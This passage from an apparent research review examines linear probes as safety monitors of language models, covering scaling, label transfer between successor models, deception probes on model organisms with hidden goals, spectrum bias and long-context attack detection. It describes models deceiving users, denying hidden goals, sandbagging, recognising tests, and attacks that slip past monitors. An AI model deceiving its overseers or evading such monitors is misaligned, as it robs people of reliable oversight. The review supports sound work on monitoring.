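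These figures overstate the law's accuracy, because neighbouring model sizes differ little in error and many of the errors are small. If the true error is 0.06, a forecast that misses by 0.02 is off by a third. The law came within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last. Forecasts were less accurate with fewer labels, and most developers have far fewer than a million. Across all label counts, only 47% of 702 predictions were within 0.02 of the true error.

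The law's advantage is clearer when it is used to predict results for much larger models. When Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict results for the 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter ones, 68% of the predictions with the most labels were within 0.02 of the actual result, compared with 23% when they assumed no change.

The benefit of size varies a good deal by task. These are the results for streaming probes on Qwen2.5:

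| Task | Error multiplied by, per doubling in size | Labels for AUROC of 0.90, 3B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 1,400 | 460 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 2,800 | 2,100 | 780 |
| Truth | 0.86 | Not reached | 17,000 | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | Not reached | 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 15,000 | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 410,000 | 150,000 | 88,000 |

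The 14-billion-parameter model needed about 200 times as many labels when harmful requests were inside jailbreaks. A developer who knew only how a probe performed on plain requests would have badly underestimated the labeling required.

The effect of size also varies by family. On the truth data, doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5, 0.79 for Gemma-4, 0.89 for OLMo-3 and 0.93 for Ministral-3. Error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, but the effect was smallest for policy violation on Gemma-4, where doubling the size reduced error by less than 3%. On the truth data, the fitted lines also give about the same error for Qwen3.5 at nine billion parameters as for Qwen2.5 at 72 billion, so a new generation can reduce error as much as an eightfold increase in size.

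A developer needs several model sizes to estimate a slope. In one of the six pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, the larger model had the higher error even with a million labels. Estimates became stable only with about four sizes spanning a factor of ten. A developer with only one predecessor model can't fit the law and would have to use a slope from another model family.

It is also unclear why larger models are easier to probe. On the truth data, the reason may be that they have learned more facts, since a probe can't find knowledge that a model lacks. The sycophancy data should remove this advantage, because Wu and Wei kept only facts that a 0.5-billion-parameter model had judged correctly, yet size helped more there. But the filter may not have worked well, because many pairs may have passed by chance. The small model had to label the true statement true and the false one false, which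 random guessing would do for a quarter of pairs, and only about an eighth passed. More training also helps at a fixed size. The error of last-token probes on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released base model.

The main results all come from base models, but deployed models have had further training. In a smaller test on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, last-token probes on the truth data made 13% to 40% fewer errors than on the base models at 100,000 labels. The laws fitted to base models overestimated the chat models' error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. So the forecast may be too pessimistic for chat models, although the test covered only one task and one model family.

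Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Wu and Wei could compare only two such models with ordinary models of the same family, and both behaved like models with somewhat fewer total parameters. No model in the study had more than 72 billion parameters.

The data are also unlike real traffic. Half the examples are positive, and nearly every negative closely resembles a positive, whereas most real prompts are obviously harmless. The test examples were also constructed the same way as the training examples. Wu and Wei's error rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but they do not predict how often a deployed probe will be wrong.

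### Evidence from other studies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They trained logistic probes to detect deceptive answers on Llama-3 models from one billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. AUROC was above 0.98 on every model and tended to rise with size, particularly for Llama. This supports the direction of Wu and Wei's result and extends it to a model more than five times as large, but the scores are too close to the maximum to confirm the shape of the curve. False alarms also tended to fall with size. At 90% recall, the probes flagged less than 3% of truthful answers on all models above one billion parameters.

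Those figures apply when the training and test answers come from the same source. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on answers written by other models and tested it on an eight-billion-parameter Llama's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high recall. Training on the model's own answers and testing on other models' answers reduced performance much more at 70 billion parameters than at eight billion. Using a larger model therefore does not prevent the errors that arise when training data differ from the cases the probe meets in use.

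In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a steeper improvement. They asked Qwen2.5 models and their DeepSeek-distilled versions to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained a probe on each model to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% in models of seven billion and above, and over 90% in the larger distilled model. But each model wrote its own arguments, and small models were worse at arguing for a wrong answer. A separate evaluator judged 66.5% of the smallest model's responses to be deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Part of the trend may therefore come from better test material rather than more readable activations.

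The evidence conflicts most clearly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish safety tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) probed 15 models from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal grows with size as a power law. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing unusual patterns and possible training-data contamination. The Qwen results in the appendix do not follow the trend.

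In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied much the same method to more model sizes within each family and found no such law.

| Family | AUROC, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
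| Llama 3.2 (1B, 3B) | 0.873, 0.694 |

In all three families, the largest model had a lower AUROC than at least one smaller model. With 400 test items, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so drops of 0.10 or more are unlikely to be due to chance. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test items and found none.

In both studies, the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the test items, which inflates every result. Chaudhary and colleagues also plotted how far AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which ranks the cases backwards, would count as highly as one at 0.7. This measure is reasonable for testing whether a model contains the information, but a deployed monitor with an AUROC of 0.3 would flag the wrong cases.

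The difference in method probably explains much of the conflict with Wu and Wei. Manek built mean-shift probes from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts and tested them on a separate dataset. Wu and Wei used up to a million labels and tested on more of the same kind of data. A larger model could separate tests from ordinary use more cleanly, yet a probe built from 203 synthetic pairs could still find the wrong direction in its activations. Evaluation awareness may also scale differently from truth or harm. Manek's design is closer to what a developer does when reusing an old training recipe, because the developer also trains on a small, fixed dataset and then applies the probe to different traffic.

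Manek's results also show that the choice of layer may need to change with model size. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was 97% of the way up the three-billion-parameter model but 2% of the way up the 14-billion one. For the truth data, Wu and Wei found the best layer between 64% and 80% of the way up at every size. A rule such as "use the layer at 70% of depth" would have worked for the truth data but failed for the property Manek tested.

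### A readable model and a reusable probe

Wu and Wei measured how accurate a probe can be when it is trained on the model being probed. This doesn't establish whether an old probe can be reused, because a new probe can be highly accurate on a model where the old one fails.

Llorente-Saguer provides an example from Gemma-3, at a single model size. Mean-shift probes trained on the base model and on the chat model each had an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher on their own model, so a newly trained probe worked on both. But the two probe directions were 73° apart. On the chat model, the base model's probe had an AUROC of 0.92, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 18%, compared with 75% for the chat model's own probe. In the other three families, using the base model's probe on the chat model lowered AUROC by at most 0.01.

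Wu and Wei trained a new probe for every model, so their results are not evidence that a probe with fixed weights transfers between models, as Bakker and Louizos reported from one billion to 70 billion parameters. The laws for AUROC also don't show where to set the new probe's threshold.

Wu and Wei also fitted their scaling laws to the share of cases missed at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the curves fitted about as well as they had for AUROC. This suggests that recall also improves regularly with model size, although the fit used existing measurements and did not forecast results for an unseen model. Recall may still be too low to be useful. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves with equal spread, the fall in error from 0.18 to 0.056 on the truth data corresponds to a rise in recall from about 15% to 47% at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe would then miss about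 half of the false statements even on the 72-billion-parameter model with a million labels.

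## Labels that depend on the model's own behaviour

Wu and Wei could use one set of labels for every model because each label depended only on the text. But developers also want probes for what a model does, such as lying, flattering a user or complying with a harmful request. Labels based on one model's behaviour may be wrong for a successor that behaves differently.

### Input labels and behaviour labels

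Unlike an input label, which depends only on the prompt, a behaviour label depends on what the model does with the prompt, and sometimes also on what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies "knowing falsehoods", which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. Sometimes the transcript is enough to establish the falsehood, as when a tool reports that a payment failed and an agent tells the user it went through. But when a model denies having a hidden goal, the label depends on whether it has one. The paper compares two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one had it. Nobody could have told the lies from the honest denials by reading the text, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

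| Label | What it depends on | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for malware | The prompt | Nothing, the old label holds |
| The agent's report contradicts a tool result | The transcript | New labels for the new model's transcripts |
| The model gives in to the user's opinion | What this model does | A new run of every prompt |
| The model lies about its goals | What this model believes | New evidence of its beliefs, then a new run |

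The same tasks can produce very different labels for different models. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, each involving some pressure, such as a broken tool or a notice from someone in authority. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. Among runs with a clear verdict, the judge found deception in 59 of 466 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. It found deception in 62 of 414 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 of 405 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

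A probe for bad behaviour is harder to test on a successor that behaves better. A developer who replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 5 and kept the old labels would count 59 tasks as deceptive, although the judge found no deception in any Opus 5 run. Correct labels would leave no positive cases, so the developer could not measure the probe's recall. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of deception, a developer would need about 5,800 runs to collect 100 deceptive ones, the bottom of the range that Van Calster and colleagues recommend.

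Labels that depend on beliefs take even more work. For one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model every exam question ten times and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer and looked for cases where the model followed it. After further filtering, each model had its own test set, with sizes ranging from 197 to 601 questions.

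### Changed labels or a lost direction

Alpman and Altun tried to measure how much of a probe's loss comes from changed labels. Their sycophancy probe predicts whether a model will change its answer to match the user's stated opinion. They ran 600 prompts through four models, labelled each model's behaviour separately, and moved probes between the models by rotation. Mean-shift probes fell from 0.78 on their own model to 0.71 on another, while logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Mean-shift probes for harmful requests had lost only 0.002 when moved by the same method.

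One reason is that the models gave in on different prompts. Cohen's κ measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of prompts on which the labels agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On all 300 test prompts κ was 0.53, but this includes prompts where the user's opinion matched the model's own answer, so it had nothing to give in to. Where the user contradicted both models, κ was only 0.26.

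The models still agreed on 70% of those prompts, but two models that each gave in on a random 71% of prompts would agree on 59% by chance (0.71² + 0.29²). The real models exceeded that by 11 percentage points out of a possible 41, which gives a κ of about 0.26.

This much disagreement is enough to make an old test set misleading. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, both models give in on 56, neither gives in on 14, and each gives in alone on 15. A perfect probe for the successor's behaviour would flag 71 prompts. Against the old labels, its recall would be 56/71, or 79%, and its false-positive rate would be 15/29, or 52%, so the developer would probably discard it. A probe that exactly reproduced the old model's behaviour would get a perfect score on the old labels but be wrong about the successor on 30 prompts.

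Alpman and Altun split the loss by adding an intermediate step, in which they ran the source model's probe on the source model's own activations but scored it against the target model's labels. Any fall at this step comes from changed labels, because the probe and the activations are unchanged. They then applied the probe to the target model's activations and attributed the remaining fall to a lost direction. The two models may also differ in how predictable they are, but this difference averages to zero because every model serves equally often as source and target.

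| Prompts | Probe | Own model, own labels | Own model, other's labels | Moved to the other model | Loss from labels | Loss from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Mean-shift | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| All 300 | Logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 0.126 | 0.071 |
| User contradicts both models | Mean-shift | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.113 | 0.002 |
| User contradicts both models | Logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 0.192 | 0.188 |

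Changed labels account for 31% of the mean-shift probe's loss on all prompts and 98% on prompts where the user contradicts both models. The 31% figure is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the loss from labels runs from −0.013 to 0.066. The prompts also cover only 32 different claims.

The 98% does not show that the probe detects a model's decision to give in. If it did, it would have followed the other model's decisions when reading that model's activations, and should have scored about 0.91 however much the two models disagreed. It scored 0.798, which is no better than predicting the other model's behaviour from the source model's own activations. The probe may mainly detect what makes a prompt tempting to any model. Or it may pick up some of the other model's decision but lose accuracy in the rotation, and the two effects happen to cancel.

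### Deception probes

Many later studies build on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained it on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, so the training labels came from the instructions. For the main tests, they had the same model respond in scenarios that encourage deception and graded its answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one of these scenarios, in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and a denial counts as deceptive. Another model might refuse to trade, or trade and then confess, so the first model's answers and grades would not apply to it.

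The original results overstated recall even on Llama-3.3-70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and recall fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

Deception probes also transfer poorly from one type of lie to another on a single model. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four types of lie not in the training data. Logistic probes had an average AUROC of 0.47, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same type. At the deeper of two layers, AUROC was 0.84 for lies about whether the model was a human or an AI, but 0.13 for lies in which the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Random errors in the labels would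 pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain a reversal this strong. The probe must have been responding to something more common in the honest answers.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108.

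Models differ in how they deceive. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, outright false claims made up 65 of the 66 cases that the judge could classify for GLM 5.3 FlashX. Leaving out something the user needed to know accounted for 14 of 58 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five of nine for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A probe that detects false claims in one model may therefore miss deception by omission in its successor.

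A more capable successor may also recognise that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of the prompts implausible. When asked to guess the job of the prompts' author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may say false things without trying to deceive anyone, as an actor does. If an older model took the same scenario seriously, the two models could give identical answers that need different labels.

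Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it admit otherwise. They concluded that Gemini probably believed the prompt, in which case its answers were honest. A separate problem arose with Gemma 3 27B, which gave wrong answers to users who claimed to be building a bioweapon. One benchmark would have labelled these answers as lies, but the model often went on to tell the user that it was being unhelpful on purpose.

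The evidence on capability is mixed. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told or pressured the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 model organisms (models deliberately given a bad trait for study) to hold a hidden belief or goal and deny it. For the three detectors that didn't read the model's written reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest cases left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

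Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with seven of the same organisms and one of their own. Their probes had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. They used far more varied training data, and AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, does not penalise a badly placed threshold. They also trained a new probe on each organism's activations, so their results are evidence that the recipe can be reused but provide little evidence about frozen probes.

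### Transcripts written by another model

One way to avoid relabelling is to run old transcripts from other models through the successor, which keeps the labels fixed. This works well for labels that describe the input, but in the case of deception the successor is only processing another model's lie. Its activations may represent that a statement is false without representing an intention to deceive.

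Anthropic's 2025 study of low-compute monitors based some of its labels on another model's behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on a Claude 3 Sonnet model, but around 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people who had attacked Claude 3.5 models. The researchers kept the prompts whose responses a separate classifier judged harmful. The probes read only prompts, and a prompt that extracts dangerous biological information from one model is a reasonable positive case for any other. But the test set omits attacks that would have worked only on the monitored model and attacks whose harmful responses the classifier missed. Cunningham and colleagues also caution that the attackers were not trying to evade the probes.

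*Telling FIBS* provides the best evidence that other models' text can be used to train probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts whose labels depend only on the text. They made most of them by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to material from existing datasets. No model they probed had written more than 3% of the transcripts.

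They then tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a secret side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". "No" is false if the agent has been working on the side task, so a probe for false statements can detect a harmful action. The best AUROC was 0.987, and performance was still improving at the largest training set size. More varied training data may explain why these probes did better than the one in Hollinsworth's earlier study, which raised many false alarms after training on other models' answers. However, all the agents that misbehaved were following instructions, so the result may not apply to a successor that deceives without being told to.

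Another option is to use one fixed model to read every agent's transcripts. Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts from Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM's activations. Replacing the agent would not change the reader's activation space, so the probe would need no translation. However, this method requires an extra model run for every transcript, and the probe has no access to the agent's internal state beyond what its text reveals. AUROC for false claims was 0.979, but with a threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 7 of 37 deceptive transcripts.

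### When the labels are wrong

In medicine, the reference standard is the method doctors use to establish who has a disease, such as a biopsy. If its results are wrong, researchers will misjudge any test they evaluate against it. There is no equivalent of a biopsy for deception, so researchers rely on judge models, written reasoning or knowledge of how they trained the model.

A judge's lie labels can become less reliable when a successor model lies less often. Suppose a judge misses 10% of lies and wrongly labels 1% of honest transcripts as lies. In 1,000 transcripts containing 100 lies, it labels 90 lies correctly and mislabels about nine honest transcripts. A perfect probe flags only the 90 real lies among these 99, so its apparent recall is 91%. If the successor lies in only ten of 1,000 transcripts, the same judge labels nine lies correctly and mislabels about ten honest transcripts,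 and the same probe's apparent recall falls to 48%.

If the judge's error rate were 1%, about four of the seven GPT-6 Astra runs it labelled deceptive would be mislabelled. The true rate is probably lower, since the judge found no deception in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5. If the judge is equally accurate for both models, that result implies an error rate below about 0.6%. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the nine models under test.

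Using a model's written reasoning as the reference standard creates a more systematic error. Smith and colleagues point out that this standard labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down. A probe that detects only written deception would then appear to catch all deception. The error would be more serious if successors learned to deceive without writing down their plans.

Incorporation bias arises when a test's result helps decide the diagnosis used to judge that test. If doctors diagnose sepsis partly because a sepsis score is high, the score will look more accurate than it is. A developer would make the same mistake by using an old probe to find deceptive cases in a successor's traffic and then testing the probe on those cases. The probe would already have flagged every one of them, so its measured recall would be 100%. Similarly, a probe whose scores shaped the successor's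 training no longer provides independent evidence about that successor.

Cooney and colleagues report a related problem in their own study. They wanted organisms that held the beliefs they denied, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it. They verified the beliefs by reading the models' reasoning. One of their four detectors, a judge that read the same reasoning, did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They acknowledge that their selection favoured the judge. The check excluded organisms whose beliefs never appeared in their reasoning, and the judge would do worst on those.

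Researchers can also bias a result by correcting labels after seeing it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on one organism, a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it. They investigated and concluded that the model may not have believed it had this goal when denying it, which would make the denials honest. This is supported by AUROC rising to 0.93 when they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the model's context. They may well be right, but rechecking labels only where a probe fails can only improve its score. A fairer check would also recheck the labels for organisms on which the probes succeeded.

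## Spectrum bias in probe test sets

A test set with correct labels can still give misleading results if its cases are easier than those the probe has to classify in use. Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Most probes can tell a request for bomb-making instructions from one for a bread recipe. Prompts from security engineers, crime novelists and careful attackers are much harder to classify, and a test set without them overstates how well a probe works.

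### Severe cases and healthy controls

Suppose researchers test a blood marker for cancer on patients with advanced tumours and on healthy students. The marker may separate the two groups perfectly. But a doctor would use it on people with vague symptoms. Some of them have small tumours that release little of the marker, and others have a harmless illness that also raises its level, so recall would be lower than in the study and the false-positive rate would be higher.

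In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease unless the study includes a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a cancer marker that looked promising at first but later disappointed doctors. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) notes that the 1978 paper did not use the term "spectrum bias". Some researchers prefer "spectrum effect" because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out, a result from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group, and the error comes from applying it to everyone else.

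Studies of this effect often measure accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

[recall / (1 − recall)] ÷ [false-positive rate / (1 − false-positive rate)]

A test with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16. At 90% and 10%, the ratio is 81, about five times as high. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* found a similar gap, a factor of 4.9, for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this estimate alone doesn't establish that the effect exists. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. It concluded that design flaws can inflate accuracy estimates, and named unrepresentative patients as one of the two most serious flaws.

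Some reviews have not found that easier controls make a test look more accurate. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of software that detects a hip disease, eight studies with healthy controls had a pooled recall of 89% and a false-positive rate of 7%, compared with 95% and 4% in four studies whose controls had other diseases. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found little change in accuracy after leaving out four studies that had recruited controls with no suspected tuberculosis. These comparisons are weak evidence either way, because the studies differ in more than their controls. A probe developer can get a much clearer answer by running one probe on both easy and hard cases.

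The positive cases in a probe's test set can be too easy, which inflates recall, or the negative cases can be too easy, which lowers the measured false-positive rate. The test set can also contain too large a share of positive cases, which changes neither rate but makes a flag look more likely to be correct than it will be in use.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Tsatsos measured how harder negatives affected the four base-model probes trained on XSTest. The test set had 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless but alarming ones from OR-Bench, plus 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request for three tips on staying healthy. Each probe used its default threshold of zero.

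| Base model | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | AUROC, toxic against alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 0.840 |

When the negatives were the ordinary instructions, every probe had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. Both comparisons used the same probes and toxic prompts, so the difference between excellent and mediocre scores came entirely from the choice of harmless prompts. Some of the apparent false alarms may be labelling errors, since the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process.

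Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to the distilled models. The probes flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but harmless prompts, although their AUROC had hardly changed.

A probe's AUROC on a mixed test set is a weighted average of its AUROCs against each kind of negative. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 against ordinary prompts and 0.70 against alarming ones. If 5% of the negatives are alarming, its overall AUROC is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.97. If half are alarming, it is 0.84. Two papers can therefore report very different figures for equally good probes.

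False-positive rates also depend on the mix of prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts, averaged over seven benchmarks. On two of these, which contain programming tasks and mathematics problems, it flagged nothing. On Alpaca, which is closer to what people ask a chatbot, it flagged 3% to 6%. None of the seven benchmarks was designed to contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the average is a poor estimate of the false-positive rate for the users most likely to suffer false alarms.

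The mix also matters after deployment. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 35% of alarming ones. If 5% of harmless traffic is alarming, the overall false-positive rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 35% = 2.7%

If the alarming share rises to 20%, the rate becomes

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 35% = 7.8%

On a service with ten million harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from 270,000 to 780,000 with no change to the probe, its threshold or the language model.

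The hardest negatives share a topic with the positives. For instance, a security researcher building a content filter has to work with the same harmful instructions that an attacker wants. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes from five models on matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. It found that a probe can separate broad categories well but still block legitimate work on the same topic or miss harmful requests.

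One reason is that scores vary between topics. Suppose the harmful request in one pair scores 3 and its harmless partner 2, while in another pair the scores are 1 and 0. The probe ranks both pairs correctly. But any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one that scored 2.

Prompt difficulty can also depend on the language model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a harmless request for synonyms that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but a detector that used activations from the user's instruction raised a false alarm. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the detector raised an alarm only when it used activations from the chat-template tokens after the instruction, reproducing the model's own excessive caution. Hard negatives collected from one model's mistakes may therefore not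 cover its successor's mistakes.

### Text-only baselines

Probes may raise false alarms on alarming words because flagging those words improved their accuracy in training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained new probes on seven chat models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, using harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two harmful datasets that were not used in training.

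Larger models did not solve the problem. With one of the training sets, probe recall on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 29% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Each probe was trained on the model it was tested on, so this is a failure of recipe reuse. Retraining on the same unrepresentative data gave the larger model a probe with the same weakness.

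To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but at most 17% after GPT-4o also rephrased them. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain words such as "kill". The probes had apparently learned phrasing and trigger words typical of harmful prompts.

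A text-only baseline, such as Wu and Wei's bag-of-words classifier, can expose this weakness before deployment. A similar classifier in Wang and colleagues' study was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets.

Wang and colleagues' evidence fits a narrow conclusion about training data better than their broader claim that the weakness is inherent to probing. Any difference in style between the harmful and harmless datasets was enough to separate the classes. XSTest uses the same alarming words in both classes, and Tsatsos's probes, trained on XSTest, beat the best text-only classifier on it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On OR-Bench, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes detected something beyond the words, but how much depended on the model and the test set.

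For agents, a probe can rely on shortcuts unrelated to wording. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied six open models working in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read an injected instruction with other moments in the same sessions. A baseline that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 to 0.75 when the comparison was with "clean twins", the same moments without the injection.

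The probes had the same weakness. At the default threshold, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. When Kale and Vishwanath added both kinds of case to the training data as negatives, these figures fell to 17% and 11%. The new probes still caught 96% of attacks written as plain text.

The improvement carried over only partly to applications that were not in the training data. False alarms stayed low there, but at the default threshold the new probes caught 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the old ones. Adding hard negatives can therefore reduce recall in a new setting, so a developer who adds them also needs to retest the probes on positives.

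### Attacks that are harder to find

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made their test sets for Gemini's cyber-misuse probes differ from the training data. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, set thresholds on a separate collection of short prompts, and tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or near the end of a large body of code.

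The data also included hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected short examples, such as a question about how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The longer examples were synthetic conversations that seemed to build towards an attack but never became malicious.

The next table compares three probes. The first averages a linear score over all tokens. The second takes the highest value of a moving average of that score. The third uses a small neural network to score and weight the tokens, then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Kramár and colleagues selected the third probe for further tests.

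| | Average | Highest moving average | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
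| Spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Hidden in a narrative | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack because the harmless tokens far outnumbered the harmful ones. Suppose a prompt contains 100 attack tokens that each score 5 and 899,900 other tokens that each score −1. The average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

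Taking the highest moving average finds the attack, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a short stretch with a high score. This probably explains why the second probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.0% on short ordinary prompts to 13.6% on long ones. The selected probe largely avoided both problems without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

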